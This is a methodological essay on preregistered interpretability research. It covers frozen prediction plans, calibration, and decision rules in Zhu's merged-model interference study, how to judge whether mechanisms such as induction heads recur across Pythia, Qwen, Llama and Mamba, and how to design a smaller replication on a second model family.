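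The audit also casts doubt on two of the official verdicts. The prediction of a ratio between 1.3 and 2.0 failed because the 16-bit measurements gave 1.02 to 1.15, but later 32-bit measurements on a smaller set of cells gave 1.81 to 1.90. Another prediction, that task pairs with extreme geometry would show about the same local generation as the others, held in the 16-bit data, but rounding alone could have produced that result. Zhu was right to leave both verdicts unchanged, because the plan had specified 16-bit measurements. A short pilot at higher precision would have exposed the problem before the plan was frozen.

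### Unit of analysis, exclusions and decision rule

Zhu trained a network on each task three times, with a different seed each time, and tested 60 prompts of each type. Prompts run through the same trained network are not independent trials, because its quirks affect them all. The plan therefore treated the seed as the unit of analysis and usually required all three seeds to agree in direction. Zhu acknowledges that, if there were no effect, all three would still land on the predicted side one time in eight, so passing one such test is weak evidence.

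*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) also used the network as its unit of analysis, but had more networks. Tomaszewski built artificial networks of 24 components with known roles and tested whether a learning program could use the results of earlier trials to predict the effect of disabling components. Each network counted once, however many of its components the program had disabled. The first experiment used five seeds for a pilot and 20 new seeds for the confirmatory test, and the final analysis excluded the pilot results.

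The plan also needs rules for excluding networks, because researchers who can drop networks after seeing their scores can push the average toward the result they want. Tomaszewski's rules barred removing a seed because of its result. A network that failed the construction check before the experiment counted as a protocol failure, and researchers could not replace it without disclosing the change.

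The decision rule sets out what conclusion will be drawn from each possible result. Its thresholds depend on the experiment, but it should cover disappointing results. In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, a study of how small code models repair their own failed programs, İşcan (2026) calculated that if the true effects were half as large as expected, the tests would detect them only 16% to 38% of the time. İşcan therefore committed in advance to calling a non-significant result in the right direction "failed to confirm" rather than "refuted".

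### Seven versions of one plan

Version 1.0 of the plan, which Zhu dates to 2 August 2026, contained the hypotheses, estimators, units and a decision tree. Version 1.1 fixed the denominator, 1.2 the hardware and number formats, 1.3 the batching and order of averaging, and 1.4 the order of the stages. According to the log, all five versions came before any results on the model's internal activations.

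Versions 1.5 and 1.6 came after the first main experiment. In v1.5, Zhu set predictions for the next experiments, including the removal of the cross-term, but did not change the first experiment's verdicts. The amendment was legitimate because the new predictions concerned data that did not yet exist. Before the rounding audit ran, v1.6 set out how to interpret its results.

Seven of the fourteen original predictions come from a separate memo, which Zhu wrote after looking at two pilot cells but before running the other experiments. The table below lists all fourteen in plain words.

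| Prediction | Confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Local generation is larger for code and safety than for code and math | 70% | Held |
| It is 1.3 to 2.0 times as large | 70% | Failed |
| On math prompts the gap is less than half as big, but still positive | "High" | Held |
| Plain prompts produce over 1.5 times as much local generation as prompts in an instruction template | 60% | Failed, reversed |
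| Local generation makes up 4–8% of the cross-term | "High" | Split |
| A second estimate of local generation matches the first in a set pattern across layers | "High" | Split |
| All numerical checks pass | "High" | Held |
| Removing the cross-term works better than every control | 65% | Held |
| Removal has a much larger effect on plain prompts than on templated ones | 55% | Held |
| Removal has over 1.3 times the effect for code and safety as for code and math | 50% | Held |
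| Existing metrics distinguish neither task pairs nor prompt formats | 70% | Split |
| At least one of three new direction measures predicts interference in unseen pairs | 45% | Failed |
| Pairs with extreme geometry show similar local generation | 60% | Held |
| The interaction is over twice as strong for unequal mixes of two tasks | 55% | Failed |

Seven predictions held and four failed. Three split, meaning the general claim held but a number or another part of the prediction was wrong.

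Stating a confidence for each prediction lets readers check whether the researcher is well calibrated. Nine of Zhu's predictions have both a numerical confidence and a clear outcome. Their confidences add up to 5.3 expected successes, and 5 held. That is close, but nine predictions are too few to show much. If they were independent, chance alone would typically move the total by about 1.5 in either direction. Zhu was also only slightly more confident in the five that held (60% on average) than in the four that failed (57.5%). Four other predictions had "high" confidence instead of a number, and two of them had split outcomes. Readers can't score these four properly, because "high" could mean 75% or 99%.

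### What an outsider cannot verify

The dates in the log don't match the paper's account of the timing. Zhu reports that two estimates of the same quantity agree although their data were "frozen months apart", and that a repeat of one cell "months later" gave identical numbers. But one of the estimates comes from removing the cross-term at different strengths, an experiment Zhu registered in v1.5. According to the stated dates, that experiment ran after 2 August and the preprint appeared before the end of the month, so the gap was at most about four weeks. The paper also mentions six freeze versions, but its table lists seven.

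Careless drafting could explain both discrepancies. The first could also come from a wrong date in the log or from experiments that Zhu ran before the first freeze. The released hashes can't show which explanation is right, because a hash carries no date. An outsider also can't confirm that the two pilot cells were the only results Zhu had seen, or that no earlier plan exists. As in the maze project, the failed predictions are some evidence of good faith. But the paper relies on Zhu's word for its claim that Zhu froze all 81 predictions before their data existed, including those for later follow-ups and a reduced replication on Llama.

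### When the effect reverses

Zhu predicted, with 60% confidence, that the layers would create less interference when the same 60 code prompts were placed in a standard template that introduces them as an instruction. With the template, interference in the output, as measured by $R$, fell about twentyfold, but local generation, the interference the layers create, rose with all three seeds. The 32-bit measurements later showed the same rise, by a factor of 1.7 to 1.8.

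The original decision tree had no branch for a consistent effect in the wrong direction, so Zhu added one in v1.5. The prediction stayed on record as failed, and Zhu had to derive another prediction from the new interpretation, that templates hide interference without removing it. If this interpretation was right, removing the cross-term should lower $R$ much more on plain prompts than on templated ones. Zhu gave this a 55% probability, and the effect was about 13 times as large on plain prompts.

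That success was largely due to the ratio Zhu had chosen to measure, $R$. Zhu found that the template also made the denominator of $R$ about 13 times larger, because any instruction template pushes the merged model's output far from the original's. When Zhu left out the denominator, the amount of interference the intervention removed was similar for both kinds of prompt.

*Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (Richards, 2026) had a reversal in its main result. Richards studied the geometry of activations in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and measured *holonomy*, the rotation that a pair of reference directions picks up when carried around a tiny closed loop, divided by the loop's area. The rotation is zero on a flat sheet but not on a curved surface such as a globe.

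Richards predicted more holonomy on planes spanned by two sparse-autoencoder features active at that point in the text than on control planes spanned by one active and one inactive feature. The experiment covered 390 text passages, and the plan excluded nearly degenerate planes before any measurement. An effect counted as material if it reached 25%, which is 0.223 on the logarithmic scale of the analysis. The prediction counted as corroborated if the whole 95% confidence interval lay above this threshold and as falsified if the whole interval lay below it. The result was inconclusive if the interval straddled the threshold, and undefined if the data could not support the comparison.

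The result was −0.294, with an interval from −0.440 to −0.149. Active planes had about 26% less holonomy than the controls, and Richards reported the prediction as "falsified in reverse".

The last two words were not one of the four verdicts. The registered rule counts both an effect near zero and a strong effect in the wrong direction as falsified. Another prediction in the study, about the size of the activation within the plane, was also falsified, with an interval that includes zero (−0.227 to 0.039). Richards also writes that active planes carried "materially less" holonomy. If the same rule applied in the opposite direction, the whole holonomy interval would have to lie below −0.223. It ends at −0.149, so the verdict would be inconclusive. The data support a reversal but do not establish that it is as large as the plan required. A plan can avoid this ambiguity by giving reversed effects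 their own verdict and threshold.

Richards does not conclude that meaning makes the geometry flatter. The active planes used the strongest usable pair of features, so feature strength could explain the difference. The control planes also still contained one active feature. In a check run after the plan was frozen, distortion in how the reference directions travelled around the loop accounted for about 40% of the variation in the gap between the two kinds of plane. Richards reports this distortion as a possible cause and proposes a new experiment that would hold strength and distortion constant.

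### From exploratory finding to confirmatory hypothesis

An unexpected result can become a confirmatory hypothesis if the researcher writes a new plan and tests it on new data. İşcan restricted this with a single-promotion rule. In an earlier run, one of İşcan's planned claims had failed, but two unplanned comparisons looked strong. The run covered 290 combinations of a small code model and a programming task on which eight earlier attempts had failed. On balance, the models solved 18 more tasks when they started afresh than when they saw their own failed code, and 18 more when the failed code came with facts about the tests it had failed than when it came alone.

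İşcan had looked at five of the ten possible comparisons, so these two results might have been due to chance. The rule allowed one new registered test of each. The new test used only newly generated answers, and a failure would have been final. Both differences were 18 again.

Limiting each hypothesis to one promotion matters because every further test gives a false hypothesis another chance to pass. A researcher who keeps promoting the same idea until it passes is still searching for a favourable result, even if every test is registered.

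If a claim is meant to extend beyond the original tasks, prompts or networks, the new data must come from new ones. İşcan reused the same 290 combinations, so the second run confirmed the effects for those tasks but, as İşcan says, was not a replication on independent tasks. A related effect, that real test facts helped more than generic filler text, held in the main sample but changed direction in 60 combinations outside it. Language models that sample their answers at least produce new text on every run. Activations for a fixed prompt don't change, so a mechanism researcher who repeats a measurement with a new analysis seed may get the same data, and needs new prompts or newly trained networks instead. Zhu tested the new interpretation of the template result with a different intervention, but on the same prompts and trained models, so the test could not show whether the finding extended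 beyond them.

A plan should also name its primary hypotheses and rule out using secondary results to make up for a failed one. Tomaszewski registered four primary hypotheses for the first experiment on artificial networks. Three passed, but the fourth, that the program would find pairs of components that work only together, failed. The program scored 0.016 on a scale where perfect detection is 1, against 0.011 for a simple baseline. On a secondary measure, finding components that could replace each other, the program scored 0.75 against the baseline's 0.06 and beat it in all 20 networks.

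Tomaszewski reports the strong secondary result but lists the experiment as three passes and one failure. Without the rule, it would have been easy to merge the two results into a claim that the program "discovers relations between components" and leave the failure in an appendix.

Under this rule, a researcher can still change direction between experiments. Tomaszewski's earlier work used the same approach to make image classifiers more resistant to damage. The approach beat a direct search for repairs on one dataset, but on a second dataset and architecture its advantage was close to zero over 82 seeds. The program could still predict which repairs would help, so Tomaszewski made prediction the main claim of the later experiments and tested it on new networks. The paper still reports the lost advantage as a negative result.

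## When two models count as having the same mechanism

A plan to test a mechanistic claim on a second model has to state what should recur there. Suppose the original finding is that head 4 in layer 3 attends to the preceding token. That gives no reason to look at head 4 in layer 3 of another model. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping two heads along with all their weights would not change what the network computes. Head numbers are therefore arbitrary, and two networks that differ only in seed can have the same function in different heads. Models from different families may also have different numbers of layers and heads. Pythia-1.4B has 24 layers of 16 heads, while Qwen2.5-1.5B has 28 layers of 12.

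Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what could carry over instead. Trott borrows the answer from neuroscience. Nerve cells differ from one animal to the next, but researchers still sort them into types by their function, timing and connections. Trott proposes five axes along which components of two networks can correspond, and each axis would license a different claim about, for example, previous-token heads:

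- *Functional*: the components do the same thing, wherever they are. "Both models have heads that attend to the preceding token."
- *Developmental*: they appear at the same stage of training. "In both models, these heads form after about 2 billion tokens."
- *Positional*: they are in the same layer, or at the same fraction of the network's depth. "In both models, these heads are about halfway up."
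- *Relational*: they interact with other components in the same way. "In both models, an induction head in a later layer uses their output."
- *Configurational*: their weights or activations have the same geometry. "In both models, these heads occupy the same region of weight space."

Trott treats shared function as the minimum for calling two circuits the same, and the other axes as extra evidence. The configurational claim is the hardest to transfer to another model family. If one model represents each token with 768 numbers and the other with 1,536, a region of weight space in the first has no direct equivalent in the second. Researchers can then compare only relative properties, such as angles.

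### Previous-token heads in 36 networks

Trott tried out the developmental and positional axes on Pythia, a family whose developers released saved copies from throughout training and several seeds of the smaller models. The test used nine seeds at each of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), with 16 saved copies of each network. Every copy processed sentences from ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. The score of head $h$ on a sentence of $n$ tokens was

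$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\,i-1),$$

where $A_h(i,j)$ is the share of its attention that the head gives to token $j$ when processing token $i$. The sum starts at the second token because the first has no predecessor. A score of 0.9 means that, on average, 90% of the head's attention goes to the preceding token.

Trott then followed the highest-scoring head in each network through training. At all four model sizes, the score rose sharply around step 1,000 of 143,000, or roughly 2 billion tokens. One smooth curve fitted to all the networks accounted for 95% of the variation. In the larger models, the score started rising slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak.

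The heads' positions were less consistent across networks. In the smallest model, the heads tended to form in either layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Across model sizes, there was some sign of a peak in the middle layers, but overall consistency was low.

The timing does agree across networks, but the correlations overstate how closely. Training curves correlated at 0.99 on average between seeds of the same size and at 0.95 between different sizes, but any two curves that stay flat, rise once at about the same time and level off will correlate highly. All 36 networks also shared the same training data and recipe, so the experiment does not show whether the timing would hold in another model family. Trott chose this narrow comparison deliberately, reasoning that if mechanisms generalize at all, they should generalize here. The study also measured only where the heads attend. Trott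 did not remove any heads, so the study cannot show that they have the same function in each network.

### Variation between seeds as a yardstick

Comparing networks whose training differed only in the random seed shows how much networks vary by chance. Without this baseline, a difference between two model families is hard to interpret.

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared Pythia-160M with a similar-sized Mamba, a model without attention heads. They trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of both models. For each Pythia feature, they searched for the Mamba feature whose activations correlated with it most closely over a million tokens. The best matches had an average correlation of 0.74. For comparison, the average was 0.76 when they searched a second Pythia trained from another seed, and 0.81 when they trained a second set of autoencoders on the same Pythia.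 Most of the shortfall from 1 therefore comes from differences between autoencoder training runs. Changing the model's seed lowers the average by another 0.05, and changing the architecture lowers it by only 0.02 more.

That last figure may slightly overstate the similarity because Mamba has twice as many layers, which gave each Pythia feature twice as many candidates for its best match. Wang and colleagues also searched in the opposite direction and stand by their conclusion. The closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark, and both models had the same tokens and training data. Individual neurons, by contrast, showed almost no correspondence between the models.

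Developers rarely release more than one seed of a model, so for most pairs of families, researchers cannot directly measure how much of a difference between them is due to chance.

### Five claims in order of strength

Claims about a second model family range from weak to strong, as the table shows for the copying of repeated text. Each claim generally assumes those above it and adds another way to be wrong, though the claims are not strictly nested.

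| Claim | Example | Result that would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour recurs | The second model continues repeated random text | It predicts repeated text no better than fresh random text |
| The direction of a causal effect recurs | Removing the heads that the search picks out makes copying worse | Removing them improves copying, or does no more harm than removing random heads |
| The same type of component does it | Induction heads do the copying | Copying survives without them but fails when other components are removed |
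| The relative depth matches | The heads are in the middle third of the network | They are in the first or last layers |
| The size matches | Removing about five heads destroys copying | It takes 25 |

In a single-author preprint, Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, shows how quickly a claim can fail on the way down this table. Xu gave three models of about a billion active parameters the task of completing a sentence with the right one of two names, as in Mahale's experiment. All three preferred the right name on more than 99% of prompts, so the behaviour recurred. Xu then used attention patterns to pick out four kinds of heads. Two were previous-token heads and induction heads. *Name-mover heads* attend from the end of the sentence to the correct name, and *S-inhibition heads* attend to the repeated, wrong name and help to suppress it. Removing each group changed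 accuracy by these percentage points:

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

Both other models would contradict a claim from Pythia that previous-token heads are necessary for this task, because removing those heads helped in both. The kind of head whose removal did the most damage was different in each model. The choice of metric also matters. Removing S-inhibition heads from OLMoE did not change accuracy but cut the average margin between the two names from 3.95 to 0.95, so there would have been an effect to report if the plan had named the margin as its measure.

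Xu repeated the random control ten times but had only one trained network of each model. Two seeds of Pythia 1B might differ considerably, and without knowing how much, readers can't attribute the disagreement to model family. The baseline results also conflict. Xu reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name on only 57% of prompts, little better than guessing. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a clear preference in the same model using prompts generated as in the original study of the task. Even the weakest claim, that the behaviour recurs, can depend on how the prompts are worded.

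In *Architecture, Not Scale*, another single-author preprint, Venkatesh (2026) removed attention heads one at a time, most important first, until performance at copying repeated random text had fallen by 80%. This took 22 heads in Pythia-1.4B and 28 in Pythia-6.9B, but only two to six in three sizes of Qwen2.5. Removing heads impaired copying in both families, but the size of the effect differed. Venkatesh attributes the difference to Qwen's design, in which several heads share some of their weights, but acknowledges that the families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe.

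For the name task, the most important head was between half and two thirds of the way up in the Pythia models. In Qwen2.5, it was in the last layer of the smallest model and the first layer of the two larger ones, so a claim about relative depth would fail even within one family. These first-layer heads may not belong to a circuit for names. Everything later in the network depends on the first layer, and Venkatesh found that it was also critical for recalling facts in the same two models. The control heads came from other layers, so comparing against them can't rule out general damage. When Xu removed random first-layer heads from OLMo in a task about continuing sequences, accuracy fell by about 57 points, compared with 81 for the heads the search chose. But removing the top head from Qwen2.5-1.5B made the wrong name score higher than the right one, which general damage would not obviously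 do.

Some claims are about the order in which mechanisms become detectable as models grow, rather than about a particular component. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) studies how models manage, write to and read from a memory store. In Qwen-3, the features for managing the store had a detectable causal effect at a smaller model size than those for writing and reading. The same order appeared in Gemma-3. In the 1B model, the effect was 0.27 for managing, 0.06 for writing and 0.05 for reading. In the 4B model, the effects for writing and reading rose to 0.29 and 0.33. The researchers carried over only the search procedure and rebuilt the set of features from scratch for Gemma. The claim would have been contradicted if writing and reading had become detectable first.

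### Induction heads

Induction heads, which copy "urs" in the earlier example of "Mr D urs ley", are the best candidate for a mechanism that recurs widely. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines them purely by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. On the repeat, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and raises that token's score.

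Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and ablated heads more than 50,000 times. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed early in training, during the same short phase in which the models became much better at using earlier text. Trott counts these heads as matching in function, timing, relative depth and connection to a previous-token head. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that induction heads appear in Pythia at around step 1,000, just when Trott's previous-token heads do. This timing would be expected if induction heads depend on previous-token heads, but neither study had enough checkpoints to show which forms first.

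Pythia-160M is an apparent exception, since Venkatesh found no working induction circuit in it. But the model's predictions on repeated text were far worse than chance, which looks more like a fault in the test than a missing mechanism. One of its heads also had a fairly high induction score, and Yin and Steinhardt found broadly similar scores across models from 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

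Researchers still disagree about what induction heads are for. Olsson and colleagues distinguished the claim that these heads contribute to *in-context learning*, the use of earlier text to make better predictions, from the claim that they account for most of it. The researchers had strong causal evidence for both claims in small attention-only models. In large models, they rated their evidence for both as medium, and their evidence for the second was only correlational.

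Yin and Steinhardt tested the second claim on 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families. They gave each model ten worked examples of a task and one new case to solve. They compared induction heads with *function-vector heads*, whose output encodes which task the examples demonstrate. Many heads score fairly high as both kinds, so removing the top induction heads also removes some that carry task information. When they kept the top 2% of function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models above a billion parameters hurt performance about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still hurt performance seriously. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that their results challenge strong versions of the idea that mechanisms are universal.

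Part of the disagreement is about measurement. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, while Yin and Steinhardt mainly measured accuracy on tasks with examples. When Yin and Steinhardt used Olsson and colleagues' measure, they also found that induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models grew. There is good evidence that induction heads exist in many transformers and copy repeated text, but whether they drive in-context learning depends on the measure and the size of the model. A replication that registered only the prediction that induction heads recur would pass without testing whether they drive in-context learning.

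### Counterparts in models without attention

A *state-space model* such as Mamba keeps a fixed-size state and updates it at every token, instead of looking back at earlier tokens with attention heads. Mamba also has a *short convolution*, which mixes each token's information with that of the few tokens before it. The claim that attention heads do the copying must fail in such a model, so a researcher has to restate it without heads, for example as the claim that one step joins the information about A and B and a later step retrieves B when A appears again.

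Wang and colleagues tested this version on Mamba by replacing internal activations with activations from an altered input. Copying depended mainly on the state in layer 17 of 24. The convolution joined A and B and wrote them into that state one token after B. They concluded that Mamba and transformers implement the same induction algorithm, but called their comparison of the circuits qualitative.

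Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, at first reached the opposite conclusion. They trained small models of several architectures to recall pairs. For example, after "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C" the answer is 3. They corrupted the key (the first C), which made the models fail, and then restored the original activations at one position between the first and second layers. In attention models, restoring them at the value (the 3) brought performance back to nearly 100%. The first layer had evidently stored the key there, as induction requires. In the best Mamba, restoring them at the value had almost no effect, while restoring them at the final C brought performance back to the full 90%. This suggested that a single layer of Mamba was performing the entire recall without induction.

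Arora and colleagues then looked inside that layer. In nine of the ten Mamba networks that worked, the convolution had moved the key's information to the token after the value, and the state could retrieve it from there. Storage and retrieval were therefore separate steps, and they concluded that Mamba does perform induction. Their conclusion changed because they switched from a definition that requires the key to be stored in a specific place to one that requires only two stages. Both definitions are reasonable, but a researcher who can choose between them after seeing the data can report either result.

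A match that neither definition required is more persuasive than the label. Wang and colleagues, studying a Mamba trained on ordinary text, also found the information entering the state at the token after the value. Two teams thus found the same oddity in very different networks. The architecture doesn't determine the mechanism, though. On a harder task in which keys and values need not be adjacent, Mamba models trained without the convolution stored the key at the value, as attention models do.

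A functional counterpart is a fair comparison if the researcher defines the function before looking for it, without mentioning the missing component, and then shows by intervention that the counterpart performs it. Without an intervention, the comparison is only an analogy. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) assesses induction in Mamba by comparing the model's states at matching points in a repeated text, and finds that they are highly similar. But a state that summarises recent text will look similar whenever the recent text is similar, whether or not the model uses that similarity to predict the next token. This result may be a reason to run an experiment, but it can't show that Mamba has the mechanism found in transformers.

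### Whether loose definitions make recurrence trivial

Every competent language model can repeat a name from earlier in a text, so something inside it must carry the name forward. If "the same mechanism" means whatever does this, every model will have it, and testing a second family is pointless. Searching for the attention head with the highest score makes the problem worse, because the search will always find one among the several hundred heads.

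A loosely described result can appear to replicate in a second model even when the mechanism differs. For example, *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) compares how well models handle syntax in their behaviour with how well a probe can recover the syntax from their activations. Further training to follow instructions narrowed the gap between the two in both Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B, but the scores changed differently. In Llama, the probe's score fell by 23% and the behavioural score by 11%, while in Qwen the probe's score fell by 11% and the behavioural score by 14%. The paper says that the mechanism differs and claims only that the outcome is shared.

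A mapping learned between two models can also suggest a shared mechanism where there is none. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) argues that exact matching of components is too restrictive, and trains a matrix to predict a circuit in a second model from the importance of components in the first. Because training adjusts the matrix until the predicted circuit works in the second model, success on the training tasks is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. A fairer test would use tasks left out of the training.

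Defenders of functional definitions can reply that causal and relational tests restore the content of these definitions. Xu's Pythia model had the sharpest name-mover head of the three models, judged by attention patterns, so a researcher who compared only those patterns would have reported an excellent match. But removing the name-mover heads slightly raised accuracy. Removing them together with the S-inhibition heads cut accuracy by 53 points, compared with 33 for the S-inhibition heads alone, and made the model prefer the wrong name. The name-mover heads apparently matter in Pythia only in combination with other heads, which a researcher could not have learned from their attention patterns or from removing them alone.

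This reply seems right, but causal tests can also produce a false match. In the published account of how GPT-2 small does the name task, a circuit finds the names, discards the repeated one and outputs the other. Nainani and colleagues tested prompts that repeat both names. These prompts introduce John and Mary together, add that "Mary was happy", and end just before naming the person John gives a drink to. According to the account, the model should fail on these prompts, but it still preferred "Mary" about 89% of the time. It used all the same heads, with a few extra connections. The published description of the algorithm therefore didn't fit the new prompts, even though the components carried over.

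The usual test of a circuit would not have detected this. When Nainani and colleagues isolated the original circuit by replacing everything outside it with average activations, its margin in favour of the right name was 2.72, compared with 2.12 for the whole model. When the right name was mentioned three times, the margins were 3.17 and 1.23. The replacement had cut the paths through which the repetition of "Mary" could interfere with the circuit, and so had biased it towards the right answer. If a replication only requires the isolated circuit to perform at least 80% as well as the full model, this result would count as a success, so the criterion also needs an upper limit.

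## Designing a smaller experiment for the second model family

Researchers rarely repeat a whole experiment on a second model family. Zhu's main experiment on merged models had 1,296 cells: two pairs of tasks, six kinds of prompt, three training seeds, and 36 combinations of strengths for adding the two sets of weight changes. Running all of them again on a Llama model would have taken about as much compute as the original. It would also have added less evidence than 1,296 independent results would, because every cell would have come from the same Llama model and shared its peculiarities. It makes more sense to repeat a small part of the experiment and use the remaining compute on other models.

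### Choosing the cells

The smaller grid should include the cells behind the headline claim, because a long project can easily end up replicating something else. The title of Zhu's paper states that measured interference does not track the collapse of a merged model. The evidence comes from experiments on two sizes of Qwen, where the merges were extreme enough to destroy the model's skills and removing the interference did not restore them. The Llama replication covers milder merges of two tasks, so it supports Zhu's account of how interference moves through the network but does not test the title claim outside Qwen.

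The grid should also include results that could easily fail to replicate. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026), a study of the state-space model Mamba-2, repeated 102 cells on a second dataset, including 32 that tested an apparent symmetry in how the model handled line breaks. The symmetry did not hold on the second dataset, so the paper describes it as specific to the first. If the researchers had used those 32 cells for their safest findings, they might have published the symmetry as a general property of the model.

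Controls produce no findings of their own, but an effect on the new model means little without them. Zhu kept all the main controls and shrank only the larger measurement experiment. The experiment that removed the cross-term (the measured interference) had 54 runs on Qwen and 54 on Llama.

A smaller grid also means fewer tests, which would normally allow a more lenient correction for multiple comparisons. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), which studies the software around a language model, kept the stricter correction in its second registered study, on a different model. One hypothesis had three tests, for which the usual correction gives 98.3% confidence intervals. The second study used the first study's 99.44%, the level for nine tests, so results on the second model had to meet the original standard.

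### Why the largest effects shrink

Researchers may want to repeat only the cells with the largest original effects, since these seem most likely to succeed. Unfortunately, they are also the cells where measurement error is most likely to have inflated the result. Suppose the true effects are spread around an average $\mu$ with standard deviation $\tau$, and the measurement error has standard deviation $\sigma$. If both follow a normal distribution, the expected true effect in a cell that measured $x$ is

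$$E[\text{true effect} \mid x] = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(x-\mu).$$

Suppose the true effects average 10 percentage points across cells, and both the true effects and the measurement error have a standard deviation of 5. A cell that measured 20 then has an expected true effect of 15, so repeating the measurement on the same model would give about 15. A researcher who skips that repeat and gets 15 on Llama may conclude that the effect is weaker there, even if it is identical in the two models. If the true effect is 10 in every cell and the measurement error is unchanged, the largest of 20 measurements will still average about 19, and a repeat will give about 10.

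*How can we make sound replication decisions?* (Davis-Stober, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2025) calls this pattern the "winner's curse". A researcher can avoid it by choosing cells for their role in the argument, or by measuring the chosen cells again on the original model with fresh prompts and comparing Llama's results with the new figures. The second option takes little extra work because the original model is already set up.

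Some of Zhu's targets were open to this problem. The largest was the effect of placing a prompt in an instruction template. A companion study on Qwen had reported output interference of 6.91% for plain prompts and 0.34% for templated ones, a ratio of about 20. This ratio is unstable because its denominator is so small. If the templated figure had been 0.68%, the ratio would have been about 10. Some shrinkage was therefore likely on any new model, whatever its family.

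### Moving the experiment to Llama

Zhu intended to change only the base model family, so the datasets, training recipe and seeds stayed the same. Weight changes trained on Qwen do not fit Llama, so Zhu trained nine new adapters (small add-on matrices that hold the weight changes) on Llama-3.2-1B, with three seeds for each of the code, safety and math tasks.

Before merging, Zhu rescales every set of weight changes to a common size, the median for the group. The Qwen median would be arbitrary in a model whose weights have a different scale, so Zhu calculated the median for the nine new adapters and recorded it before running any of the experiment's cells. The size of the weight changes affects how strongly they interfere, so a researcher who could adjust it later could influence the result.

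The reduced grid had two task pairs, three kinds of prompt, three seeds and three combinations of strengths. This gave $2 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 54$ cells, one for every 24 in the original. The 54 runs that removed the cross-term were additional.

Zhu also had to decide where in Llama to intervene. On Qwen the interventions were at layers 3, 8, 14, 20 and 25 of 28, and Llama-3.2-1B has only 16 layers. Keeping the same relative depth gives

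$$\ell_{\text{Llama}} = \text{round}\left(\tfrac{16}{28}\,\ell_{\text{Qwen}}\right).$$

The five values are 1.7, 4.6, 8, 11.4 and 14.3, which round to layers 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14. The plan needs to state the formula because another reasonable one can give different layers. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) define relative depth as the layer number divided by one less than the number of layers. Their definition would map Qwen's layer 8 to Llama's layer 4.

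Equal relative depth may also be the wrong thing to match. When Zhu removed the cross-term from Qwen at layer 14, the remaining 14 layers rebuilt 94% of it. After layer 20 only eight layers remained, and they rebuilt 84%. Llama has eight layers left after layer 8, the counterpart of Qwen's layer 14. If rebuilding depends on the number of layers left, Llama should rebuild less of the cross-term than Qwen at the same relative depth. Matching the number of remaining layers would not work either, since Qwen has 25 left after layer 3 and Llama has only 16 in total. Averaging over five depths makes this problem fairly unlikely to change the direction of the effect, though it could still change the size.

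Mapping layers by depth is riskier when a claim concerns particular layers. Agarwal and colleagues studied calculations in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign and gets everything else right. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B both have 80 layers, so mapping by depth would leave the layer numbers unchanged. In Llama, layers 77 and 79 contributed most to writing the sign. In Qwen, layers 75 and 78 pushed towards a minus, while layer 77 pushed against them. A researcher who carried layer 77 over from Llama to Qwen would have intervened on a layer with a different role.

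Agarwal and colleagues avoided this by running the same search on every model. They chose the layers using one batch of cases and tested them on a separate batch. This takes more data than Zhu's method, but it does not depend on a mechanism being at the same depth in every model.

### Four predictions

Zhu fixed four predictions, RP1 to RP4, before training any adapter on Llama. Local generation again means the interference that a layer itself creates.

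| Prediction | Confidence | Thresholds | Result on Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP1: Local generation is nearly uniform, but interference in the output differs between task pairs and between prompt formats | 70% | Largest local generation under 1.3 times the smallest; output ratio above 1.5 for task pairs and above 2 for formats | 1.20; 1.51; 2.03 |
| RP2: The final cross-term is too large to be the sum of what the layers create | 75% | Over 3 times the limit if the layers' contributions are unrelated; over 1.2 times if they align perfectly | 6.7–24.9; 2.2–7.9 |
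| RP3: Removing the cross-term beats the controls, and works better on plain prompts than templated ones and for code and safety than for code and math | 60% | Effect and contrasts with controls above zero; format difference above zero; task-pair ratio above 1.3 | All 15 intervals above zero; +0.005, +0.002, +0.004; 2.8, 5.5, 2.6 |
| RP4: The numerical checks pass | "High" | All pass | All passed |

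RP2 has the clearest result. If each layer only added its own interference and passed on the rest unchanged, the total could not exceed the sum of the layers' contributions. In Llama the total was at least twice that sum, so later layers must amplify the interference they receive. Zhu measured local generation, the interference each layer adds, in the 16-bit format, where most of the Qwen values were rounding error. This error doesn't weaken the Llama result, because it inflates the sum and makes the prediction harder to confirm.

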